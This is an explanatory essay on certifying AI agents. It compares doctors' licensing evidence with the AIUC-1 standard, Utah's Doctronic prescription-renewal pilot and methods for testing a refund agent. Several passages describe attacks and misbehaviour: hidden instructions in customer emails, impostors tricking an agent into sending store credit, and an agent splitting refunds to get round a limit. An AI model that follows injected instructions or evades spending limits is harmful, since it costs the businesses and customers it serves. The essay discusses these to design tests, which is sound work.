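Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, used a different outcome measure: sanctions by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors and can warn them, restrict their practice, suspend them or strike them off. The researchers matched these sanctions to first-attempt marks in two sets of postgraduate examinations, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians. The largest of the five examinations had more than 37,000 candidates.

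Doctors near the bottom of the marks (the 2.5th percentile) were about 12 times as likely to have a sanction as doctors near the top (the 97.5th). For the general practitioners' knowledge test, the fitted model implies that about 4.1% of doctors near the bottom had a sanction, against 0.4% near the top, so about 96 in 100 of even the weakest doctors had none. In a randomly chosen pair of one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor, the sanctioned doctor would have the lower mark 65–71% of the time, depending on the paper, compared with 50% by chance.

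The risk fell steadily across the whole range of marks. A higher mark went with the same proportional fall in risk among good doctors as among poor ones, and Wakeford and colleagues found no mark above which the risk stopped falling. They conclude that pass marks exist "mainly for administrative and practical convenience". The ABIM study of continuing assessment found a different pattern, which would suit a pass mark that failed only the weakest doctors. According to Sensible Medicine, its second and third quarters did almost as well as its top quarter (3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter, compared with 4.1). The British study gives much better evidence about the shape of the relationship, because it covers five examinations and doesn't group doctors into quarters, but the two studies measure different outcomes and both patterns could be real.

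Practical examinations predicted sanctions better than written ones. General practitioners sit a multiple-choice paper and a three-hour test in which they see actors playing patients. With both marks in the model, scoring one standard deviation higher on the practical test was associated with 43% lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26% for the written test.

Some of the 12-fold difference comes from who the candidates were. Doctors who trained abroad had lower marks and more sanctions. Among doctors of the same sex, ethnicity and place of training, the gap in marks between those who were sanctioned and those who weren't was more than a quarter smaller, but it didn't vanish. Sanctions also start with a complaint, so they partly depend on whom people complain about.

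Many sanctions concern dishonesty or misconduct, which the examinations don't test. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that conscientiousness leads doctors both to study and to be trustworthy, in which case their examination scores partly reflect their character.

A small study from Ethiopia offers weaker support. Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024), in *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, followed 56 newly trained anaesthetists in 18 hospitals for a month. About 62% of their patients had at least one critical incident, such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Anaesthetists with higher marks in the national licensing examination had fewer incidents, but they did not adhere better to safety standards or have happier patients. The paper reports 18% lower odds of an incident for each percentage point of score, which is hard to believe because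 it would mean about 80% lower odds for one standard deviation (8.5 points). The researchers had first converted the scores to standard units, so the 18% more likely applies to a whole standard deviation. Recent in-service training had a much stronger association, with about 65% lower odds of an incident.

Results outside medicine are mixed. *Teacher Licensure Tests* (2020) reports that teachers' scores on Massachusetts licensing tests predicted both their performance ratings and their pupils' progress. For lawyers, UC Law SF describes Nevada research that found bar examination scores "bear little connection to real-world lawyering skills", while Excess of Democracy, a blog on legal education, cites studies in which lawyers with lower scores were disciplined more often. These findings may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The Nevada research relied on ratings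 by supervisors, colleagues and judges, and supervisors' ratings did not predict deaths in the study by Gray and colleagues.

### The people who failed are missing

The weakest candidates are missing from nearly all these studies because they never got to practise. Observing only those who passed weakens the measured correlation, an effect called range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less so among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

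Candidates must pass the physicians' first written paper before they can take the practical test. In the British data, among everyone who sat the written paper, a sanctioned doctor had a lower mark on it than an unsanctioned one 66.5% of the time. Among only those who went on to the practical test, the figure fell to 59.3%. This second comparison used marks from the same paper but left out many of the lowest scorers.

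Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which the psychologist Thorndike devised. Let r be the correlation among those who passed, s the standard deviation of their scores, and S the standard deviation among all applicants. The estimated correlation among all applicants is then

ρ = r(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)).

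Suppose the correlation between score and safe performance is 0.30 among certified workers, and scores are twice as spread out among all applicants. The numerator is 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.09 × 3) = 1.127, so the corrected correlation is 0.53. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in performance that the score accounts for, which is 9% among certified workers and 28% among all applicants.

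Whether a tester can assume twice the spread depends on how many applicants fail. If scores follow a bell curve, S/s is about 2 when only the top quarter pass. When 90% pass, it is about 1.2, and the correction raises the same correlation of 0.30 only to 0.35. A developer who quotes a large correction for an easy test has either made a mistake or hopes to mislead the buyer.

Psychologists made a mistake of this kind for decades. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that reviews of hiring tests took the correction for lost range from studies of job applicants and applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had mostly hired these people on other grounds, so their scores had lost little of their range. The revised estimates, which also use some newer data, lower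 the correlation with job performance from 0.54 to 0.33 for work-sample tests and from 0.51 to 0.31 for general mental ability. Sackett and colleagues advise against making any correction without a sound basis for estimating the loss of range.

The opposite error is to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it has let in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt complained of this "time-honoured fallacy".

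The formula also assumes that performance rises in a straight line with score, with the same scatter at every score. That is a large assumption for AI agents, because an agent that fails may go wrong in ways that no passing agent does. The formula also suits outcomes measured by degree better than yes-or-no outcomes such as safe or unsafe. For the yes-or-no kind, Pfaffel and colleagues found that filling in the missing results many times with plausible values and averaging the resulting estimates works better than the formula.

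### How a good examination can make a weak licence

Licensing laws rarely improve quality, even though examination marks predict deaths and sanctions. This is largely because a licence discards most of the information in the mark.

This rough calculation uses the British figures for the general practitioners' knowledge test and assumes that marks follow a bell curve. The lowest 5% of candidates would then account for about 15% of sanctions. If a pass mark kept them out permanently, the sanction rate among the remaining candidates would be about 11% lower than the rate among all candidates. That is a worthwhile gain, but it would never show up in star ratings. The other 85% of sanctions would fall on doctors who had passed. Among these doctors, who would all hold the same certificate, one just above the pass mark would be about nine times as likely to have a sanction as one near the top.

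Asemu and colleagues found that anaesthetists with higher marks had fewer critical incidents, but whether an anaesthetist scored above 50% predicted incidents slightly worse than chance. About 90% of patients who had an incident had an anaesthetist above the cut-off, compared with 82% of patients who had none. This comparison does not seem to adjust for how ill the patients were, but a regulator who relied on the cut-off would have learned nothing useful from it. In Pennsylvania, Abulela and colleagues found an association between higher licensing scores and fewer deaths. Their estimate for board certification also pointed towards fewer deaths, but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

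Compulsory courses are even worse predictors of performance. In Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, job knowledge tests correlate 0.40 with performance and structured interviews 0.42, but years of job experience correlate only 0.07. A law that requires months of attendance selects people by something much closer to years of experience than to the other two measures.

A tester of AI agents can avoid repeating this by publishing the measured rate of each kind of harmful error next to the pass-or-fail result.

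### What carries over to agents

Some health researchers want to apply the medical model to AI fairly directly. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether to license clinical AI as well as regulate it as a medical device. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes "digital boards" that would hear complaints about an AI system, put it on probation, demand repairs or revoke its licence. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* includes a proposal under which an AI would first have to match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the doctors' licensing examination. It would then work in a clinic under supervision before receiving a renewable licence for a limited set of tasks.

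The examination is the weakest part of that proposal. The evidence that marks predict deaths comes from doctors, who had all been through medical school and could lose their careers over a serious mistake, and whose marks probably reflect diligence as well as knowledge. An AI model can know a great deal of medicine without that training, a career to lose, or diligence, so a mark that predicts a doctor's conduct may be a poor predictor of the model's. The supervised period has a better foundation because supervisors observe the work itself.

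Agents can be tested more thoroughly than doctors, though. A doctor answers a few hundred questions over a few days. A tester can give the refund agent 20,000 requests overnight, which measures its error rate about ten times as precisely as 200 requests would. The tester can also repeat a single request hundreds of times to check that the agent handles it consistently, or write 500 variants of the one case that went wrong. All this strengthens generalisation but not extrapolation to real customers. If the 20,000 requests are unrealistic, the tester will have a very precise error rate for requests unlike those that real customers make.

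Agents that fail the examination can also stay in the data. A retailer can let a failed refund agent propose decisions on real requests while a member of staff makes the actual payments, and then count the harmful errors the agent would have made. With results for agents across the whole range of scores, the retailer doesn't need Thorndike's formula.

Enforceable permissions are an even bigger advantage. A medical licence restricts what a doctor may do, but the doctor has to choose to comply. If the refund agent's payment tool enforces the $200 limit, certifiers don't need to predict whether the agent will exceed it. They only need to check that the tool works and that the agent can't get around it. The limit also caps the damage from errors the test didn't predict. If an agent pays the wrong person 20 times in 1,000 requests, the retailer loses at most $4,000. But a payment limit doesn't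 stop the agent from emailing one customer's address to another, so certifiers still have to predict some kinds of harm.

Agents are easy to change, which counts against certifying them. A doctor's knowledge changes slowly, so an old mark stays informative. In the British study, the median gap between a physician's first written paper and first sanction was about four and a half years. A developer can replace the model behind the refund agent in one night, and the retailer can rewrite its instructions the next morning, leaving a certificate that describes a system that no longer exists. A tester can easily rerun the whole examination after every change, which partly makes up for this, but only if somebody reports the change.

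Identical copies are a harder problem, at least for an insurer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 shops each need one worker, and each certified worker has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the shops hire 1,000 different people, about 20 of them will be unsafe, and almost certainly fewer than 40. If the shops all run copies of the same agent, there is a 98% chance that no shop has a problem and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 20 in both cases, but an insurer that could easily pay for losses at 20 shops might go bankrupt paying for losses at 1,000. Copies are easier to fix once the fault is found, because a single repair can fix every shop, whereas 20 unsafe people would need retraining one by one.

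Copies also make it harder to find out whether the test predicts anything. Gray and colleagues could detect an 8% difference because they had thousands of different doctors. If 1,000 shops use five different agents between them, a researcher correlating test scores with harm across agents has roughly five data points, even if the agents have handled millions of refunds. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Differences in instructions and tools between shops would add some variety, but perhaps not much. The researcher could still measure each agent's rate of harmful errors from its own record. For an agent already in wide use and unchanged since, that record would be a better guide than the examination. The certificate would matter most for new and newly altered agents, which have no record yet.

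## Deciding exactly what is certified

The same software can pay refunds safely in one shop and badly in another, so a retailer learns little from a certificate for "the refund agent" unless it specifies what was certified. That could be the AI model inside the agent, the product the developer sells, the way the developer runs its business, or the product doing one job in one kind of shop. A tester can certify any of these, but the certificates would predict different things.

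### Model, company, product or task

Suppose two shops build refund agents on the same model. In one, the payment tool accepts an order number and can only return money to the card that paid for that order. In the other, the agent can pay any card the customer names, so anyone who convincingly impersonates a customer can collect the money. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies and insures agents, makes the same point in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argues that an assessment limited to the model "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled".

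A certificate for a model can still predict weaknesses that appear wherever the model is used, such as poor Portuguese or a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a customer's email. Every developer who uses the model can then learn from one round of testing.

At the other extreme, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages its AI work. An online guide by shashankvaidya99 (2026) outlines the procedure. The company decides which AI systems, roles and data its management system covers, assesses their risks and effects, and justifies including or leaving out each of 38 controls. Auditors examine the result in two stages, return in each of the next two years, and repeat the full audit in the third.

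Such a certificate gives the retailer some evidence that the developer will investigate a report of a wrong payment and review the next version of the agent before release. It also stays relevant when the developer replaces the model, while a certificate for the agent may not. But a well-run company can release an agent that makes 20 harmful errors per 1,000 refunds if it has assessed, recorded and accepted the risk.

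A certificate for the product covers the model together with the developer's usual instructions, tools and safeguards. It can predict much more about the agent's behaviour than a certificate for the model alone, at least for buyers who use the product as it comes. But many buyers change it. One shop might connect it to a different payment system and another might rewrite its instructions, and the tester has seen neither version.

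A forecast like "about two harmful errors per 1,000 refund requests" requires a certificate for one task under stated conditions, because otherwise the tester doesn't know what kind of requests to put in the test. But such a certificate is little help in predicting errors at a shop where the conditions differ. That shop has no such forecast unless someone pays for another test there.

### What AIUC-1 asks for

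AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is a useful example of a product certificate because anyone can read its requirements. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025).

An outside auditor checks the developer's controls, AIUC runs technical tests on the agent, and AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. One such auditor is BSI, the British standards body, which assesses the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent, puts the whole process at about 4–10 weeks in its *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the developer must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it.

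The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. The table sorts them by what each mainly requires, but the sorting is rough because some require both a policy and a technical measure.

| Area | Outside tests of behaviour | Safeguards and other technical measures | Policies, plans and records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Security | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
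| Safety | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Reliability | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Accountability | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Society | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 6 | 29 | 16 | 51 |

The 16 items in the documents column include a plan for what to do after a harmful output, a record of where the company processes data, and a policy on acceptable use. These may be good to have. The plan, for example, could shorten an incident. But an auditor can confirm all 16 without seeing the agent handle a request.

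The retailer learns more from the 29 safeguards. One requires the developer to restrict unsafe tool calls, which means limiting the agent to approved functions, checking each call before it runs, capping transactions and keeping a log. These controls would stop some harmful payments whatever the model does. But the standard doesn't set the size of the cap, so a refund agent with a $200 limit and one with a $20,000 limit could both comply.

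AIUC describes some of the standard's requirements as optional, including the ones on flagging risky outputs for human review and on letting users stop or redirect the agent. Within each requirement, it also divides the controls into "shoulds" and "mays". The transaction cap is a "should", but human approval for sensitive actions is a "may". A certified refund agent might therefore make an unusual payment without asking a person first.

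The list of requirements also changes. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* describes the January 2026 version, which had 49 requirements. The July release adds two, both relevant mainly to agents that write software. One requires safeguards that steer generated code away from known security flaws, such as database queries that an attacker can hijack. The other covers passwords and access keys, which a coding agent might otherwise write directly into a program, where anyone could find them. The first is irrelevant to an agent that only pays refunds. AIUC decides which requirements apply based on an agent's capabilities, design and setting, so two products can hold the same certificate after meeting different requirements.

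### Would the tests catch a wrong payment?

The six outside tests are the part of AIUC-1 closest to an examination. They cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, false statements presented as fact, misuse of tools, and any other risks the developer has defined. None of them directly measures how well the agent does its job, so an agent that hands over every case might do well on all six.

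They could also miss the error the retailer fears most. Suppose two customers are called Maria Lopez, and the agent sends an $80 refund to the wrong one. It has used an approved tool, for an approved purpose, within its limit. The tool test checks for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope, and this payment is arguably none of those. AIUC lists "unauthorized action" and "erroneous action" as separate kinds of failure in the incident categories it proposes to the Financial Stability Board.

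The worked example in AIUC's submission, a refund agent, has the same gap. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence consists of the tool's settings, its limits, a log of its calls and a test in which an assessor tries to provoke forbidden actions. This evidence would be useful, but it doesn't measure how often the agent makes a permitted refund to the wrong person.

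The developer's own list of risks could fill the gap. AIUC-1 requires the developer to write one and outside experts to test the risks on it every quarter. If the developer leaves "refund to the wrong customer" off the list, perhaps nobody will test for it, so the retailer should ask to see the list before asking about the results.

Buyers may learn little of this, even about a certified agent. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an agent it built to gather knowledge about how an organisation works, had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered areas including false statements, conversations about high-risk subjects, unsafe content and hidden instructions. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the model version or the tools in scope. A buyer can't tell from it whether the agent passed every test or failed 60 and had some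 of the faults repaired.

The announcement also mentions KPMG's ISO/IEC 42001 certification and names other AIUC-1 holders: Fin (customer questions), Harvey (legal work) and Cursor (coding). A certificate that suits all of these can establish that each has certain protections, but not, by itself, how often any of them gets its work wrong. AIUC more or less accepts this. In its submission, it distinguishes certification, which shows conformity with set criteria, from an assessment of one configured system in its setting, and adds that neither guarantees safety.

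### Who decides what counts as the agent

A more basic problem is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers.

A vendor could use this freedom in at least two ways. Suppose it sells five agents, four that move money and one that answers questions about opening hours. It could get only the last one certified and put the badge on its home page. Or it could get its refund agent certified but treat the part that makes payments as a separate system, so that the certificate covers only the part that talks to customers. The vendor hasn't lied in either case, and the auditor may have done good work, but the retailer is relying on a certificate that doesn't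 cover the system that moves money.

In its submission, AIUC has since defined an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. If AIUC wrote this definition into the standard, it would help settle whether a product is an agent, but it wouldn't help a vendor with five agents decide which to certify.

The same document has a more useful list of what an assessment's boundary may need to include: model versions, instructions, memory, tools, permissions, other agents, points where a person must approve, and spending limits. AIUC proposes it as guidance for banks and other financial firms, but a buyer in any industry could use it as a checklist. Zeltser similarly recommends that buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a scope that only mentions "the agent" usually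 means that the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

A vendor could still choose its safest product for certification, but publishing the scope would let the retailer see that the certified product isn't the one on offer.

Zeltser also warns that for the safety and society areas, documents alone can satisfy the requirements. The wording of the July release bears this out for society, where the developer must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. It is less true of safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests. (Zeltser's main concern, that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance, is a question of who should do the testing.)

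### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

The US state of Utah started from the task instead. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month agreement that lets the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew residents' prescriptions without a doctor deciding on each one. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law doesn't strictly allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene. Legally, the agreement is closer to a temporary licence than to a certificate. It states that it isn't an endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention it in advertising without approval.

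The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) defines the task narrowly. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

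The procedure is just as specific. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a licensed professional. Otherwise, it asks the patient about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. Any complex or conflicting case goes to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

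Supervision loosens in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Two hundred and fifty patients may be too few to test the drugs that matter most. The list runs from vitamin E to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Only five of the 192 drugs belong to the group that acts on clotting. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would take one of them. The signed text specifies 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) describes a rule under which doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. With nine classes on the agreement's list, that rule could mean up to 2,250 reviews and far better evidence about the dangerous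 drugs.

The agreement describes the task in detail but hardly describes the system. It doesn't specify a model version, and Doctronic is expected to keep improving the software using feedback from clinical outcomes. Evidence from the first 250 patients may therefore come from a different system than the one that handles patient 5,000. The agreement also lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a level that any of them must reach before supervision is loosened.

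The evidence in Doctronic's proposal also came from a different task. The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by Doctronic's chief executive, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Success at diagnosing new illnesses is modest evidence that a system can decide whether a patient should stay on a drug. Doctors' review of actual renewals is much better evidence, and is the main strength of Utah's approach.

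About three months after launch, the state published an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The state had no solid evidence of benefits yet. All this is encouraging, but because a clinician approved each renewal, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

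One of the conditions was soon in question, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. This is a question about scope, because a system that relies on the patient's own account will miss whatever the patient forgets, and a good result with records wouldn't carry over to working without them. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in a medical journal, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but the state's medical board wants it halted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

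### A scope statement for the refund agent

A good scope statement would combine Utah's precision about the task with the precision about the system that AIUC recommends. For the refund agent, it might look like this. (The details are invented.)

| Item | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| System | Refund Agent 3.2 on one named model version, with automatic model upgrades switched off |
| Instructions | The developer's standard instructions, version 14; the shop may add only its name and returns policy |
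| Tools | Look up an order (read only); search the returns policy; refund the card that paid for the order; send an email from a set of templates to the address on the order; pass a case to staff |
| Spending limit | $200 per order and $5,000 per shop per day, both enforced by the payment tool |
| Users | Adult customers of US online clothing shops who have logged in to their accounts |
| Languages | Written English and Spanish |
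| Forbidden actions | Paying any other card or account; changing a customer's details; showing one customer's data to another; promising compensation beyond the refund |
| Hand-over to staff | The agent cannot find the order; two orders fit the request; the amount exceeds $200; the customer reports fraud or an injury; the customer asks for a person |
| Shop's duties | Update order records at least hourly; answer handed-over cases within one working day |
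| Evidence | Standard and release; date of test; number of test requests; count of each kind of harmful error |

Each line rules out a way the test results could be misleading. Without the line on languages, a tester could run every request in English and a shop could then use the agent mostly in Spanish. The line on order records is needed because an agent working from yesterday's records can refund an order that staff already refunded this morning. That error would count against the agent, even though the shop's outdated records caused it.

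Different forbidden actions need different kinds of evidence. The payment tool blocks payments to another card, just as it enforces the $200 limit. No tool prevents the agent from promising a customer $50 for the inconvenience, so the certificate should report how often the agent makes such promises. A buyer who assumes that every forbidden action is impossible will overestimate how safe the agent is.

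The statement would also resolve most of Zeltser's objection. The vendor could still choose what to certify, but the payment tool is clearly inside the boundary, and a retailer could compare the ten lines with its own set-up in a few minutes.

Such a narrow certificate would be expensive if every small difference required a new one, so it could cover a range of settings, such as any spending limit up to $200. A shop that chooses $50 gets the same agent with less money at stake and more cases for staff. The tester should try both ends of the range, because the agent might respond to a low limit by splitting one refund into four. Some reductions in what the agent can do are also unsafe. If a shop removes the tool for passing cases to staff, the agent has to deal with the two Maria Lopezes by itself.

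### One more tool

Suppose the retailer adds a tool that emails store-credit codes, because some customers prefer credit to a refund and the shop keeps the sale. The change takes an afternoon, and the model, the instructions and the other five tools stay the same.

Before the change, an impostor who got into a customer's account and claimed a refund gained nothing, because the money went back to the customer's card. Now the impostor can claim to have a new email address and ask for the credit to be sent there. The agent sends a $200 code that anyone can spend. The spending limits don't help because they are in the payment tool, which isn't used to issue credit. A hundred such codes would cost the shop $20,000, four times its daily limit for refunds.

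The tester may have tested the agent against thousands of impostors and correctly recorded that none of them got any money. That result depended on the payment tool, which the new tool bypasses. The agent may be no more gullible than before, but impostors can now get money by fooling it.

Store credit isn't among the five tools in the scope statement, so this shop's agent has been outside the certificate since somebody switched that tool on. Other shops that use the certified version are unaffected. If the certificate were simply for "the refund agent", the developer, the retailer and the insurer could argue for months about whether it still covered this shop.

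The shop may not need a completely new examination. AIUC lists new tools among the changes that should lead to reassessment, but prefers a targeted one when someone can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. The tests of how accurately the agent looks up orders probably still hold, but those that involved impostors or relied on the spending limit don't. Before paying for tests, the shop could also reduce what needs retesting by having the new tool send codes only to the address on the original order and count them towards the same $200 and $5,000 limits. The tester would then have to check those two restrictions and whether the agent offers credit to customers who are entitled to a refund.

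## Choosing tests that resemble the work

Once the developer and the tester agree on a scope statement, the tester has to choose how to test the refund agent. A quiz on the returns policy would take minutes, while letting the agent deal with real customers as staff check every payment would take weeks. Tests closer to the job usually take more time and staff, and each kind of test misses different problems.

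| Kind of test | For the refund agent | Main cost | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Multiple-choice questions on refund rules | Writing the questions | Whether the agent acts on what it knows |
| Simulated tasks | Invented customers, a copy of the shop's software, no real money | Building the copy and the customers | Situations the designer didn't think of, and the way real people behave |
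| Past real cases | Last year's requests, with the staff's decisions hidden | Working out the right answer to each case | Anything that depends on how a customer would have replied to the agent |
| Supervised live work | Real requests, with staff approving each payment | Staff time | Rare harm, and errors that staff miss too |

Most published scores come from the upper half of this table. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, writes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that most testing so far has used fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving maths problems.

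### When a model passes a human examination

In *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave two early OpenAI models practice questions, the cheapest kind of test, for 1,149 professional credentials. With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-3 passed the tests for 39% of the credentials. GPT-3.5 answered every question correctly for a well-known computer hacking credential, and also passed tests for wine and beer tasters.

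All the questions were multiple choice, but the real hacking credential requires a person to break into computers, and the wine-tasting one requires tasting wine. The tests were also short, with 5,197 questions across about 1,100 tests, or just under five each. Both models are long out of date, but the study still shows how little passing a test can mean.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) ran a more careful study, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, using 14 real exams that the US nuclear regulator set for trainee reactor operators between 2015 and 2021. They marked each exam separately against the human pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up. Gemma 4, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. It passed 8 of the 14 after the researchers trained it on 3,577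 other questions from the regulator's question banks, with explanations by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in official engineering handbooks.

These papers cover general engineering but not emergency procedures or the rules of any particular plant. A human candidate must also pass a written examination about the plant and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to general knowledge and envision a model that assists a licensed operator.

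A trainee whose score rose from 52% to a pass would probably have spent months in training and learned much that the exam doesn't test, such as what to do when two instruments disagree. The model improved its score mainly by training on practice questions, so there is far less reason to think that anything else improved. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about doctors' board examinations, which come at the end of medical school.

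Examiners of people also rely on the fact that some abilities nearly always occur together. A clerk who can explain the refund rules can surely tell apart two customers called Maria Lopez, and remember ten minutes later which order the customer was asking about, so nobody sets examination questions on these abilities. An AI model can have some of them and lack others, so the tester has to check each one that the job needs.

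Knowledge questions are still worth asking because a wrong answer is informative. An agent that gives the wrong time limit for returns will get refunds wrong, and the tester can find that out with almost no effort.

### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated test lets the agent act on copies of the shop's order database and payment tool, usually with another AI model playing the customer. Most of the cost is in setting up the test, and each extra request is then cheap. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) points out that tests of real work are expensive to build and keep up to date, and uses AI models to create the exams. That should cut the cost a good deal, though a model that writes a test may overlook the same situations as the model that takes it.

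Even tests built around written rules can miss many of them. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 legal requirements. The common method, which crosses invented types of customer with types of situation, produced scenarios that covered 33.1% of the requirements. Their own method, which starts from a structured description of the industry's rules, covered 48.3%. That still left more than half of the requirements untested, and it wasn't clearly better than simply asking a model for scenarios. Someone testing a refund agent can at least list the rules in the returns policy and write scenarios for any that the test doesn't yet cover.

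Test designers also make mistakes. τ-bench is a widely used simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Researchers who checked its 50 airline tasks found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Because of such errors, a careful agent can do the right thing and still fail.

A subtler weakness is the simulated customer, and the best evidence on it comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them invented medical situations, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants had to choose the right kind of care, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could each consult a chatbot built on a different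 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

Given the full written case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot did about as well at choosing care and better at naming conditions.

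Some knowledge was lost in what people told the chatbots, and more was lost in how they used the replies. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's opening message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but mixed it with wrong suggestions, and people were poor at picking the right one.

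Neither of the cheaper kinds of test predicted this. The models mostly passed licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices of care also varied surprisingly little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. How often they named a relevant condition in a given situation had no detectable relation to how often real people did.

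These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking users for the information they need. A refund agent also acts by itself, so customers don't have to choose among its suggestions, but it still depends on what they tell it. A simulated customer probably gives an order number and describes the fault in a complete sentence, while a real one might have three orders open and write only "still waiting for my money".

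Testing with real people needn't be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, excluding fees and the doctors' time. A certifier could hire a few hundred people to ask for refunds from a copy of the shop, and compare their results with those of the simulated customers. If the results agree, the certifier can rely on the simulation for the other 20,000 requests.

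### Cases from real work

Tests built from past cases depend much less on the designer's imagination. The tester takes, say, 2,000 of last year's requests, hides what the staff decided, and has the agent decide them. These requests already contain misspelt names and half-remembered dates. But if the agent asks for something last year's staff didn't, such as a photo of a torn sleeve, the tester can't supply it. Staff also made mistakes, so somebody has to recheck their decisions before using them to grade the agent.

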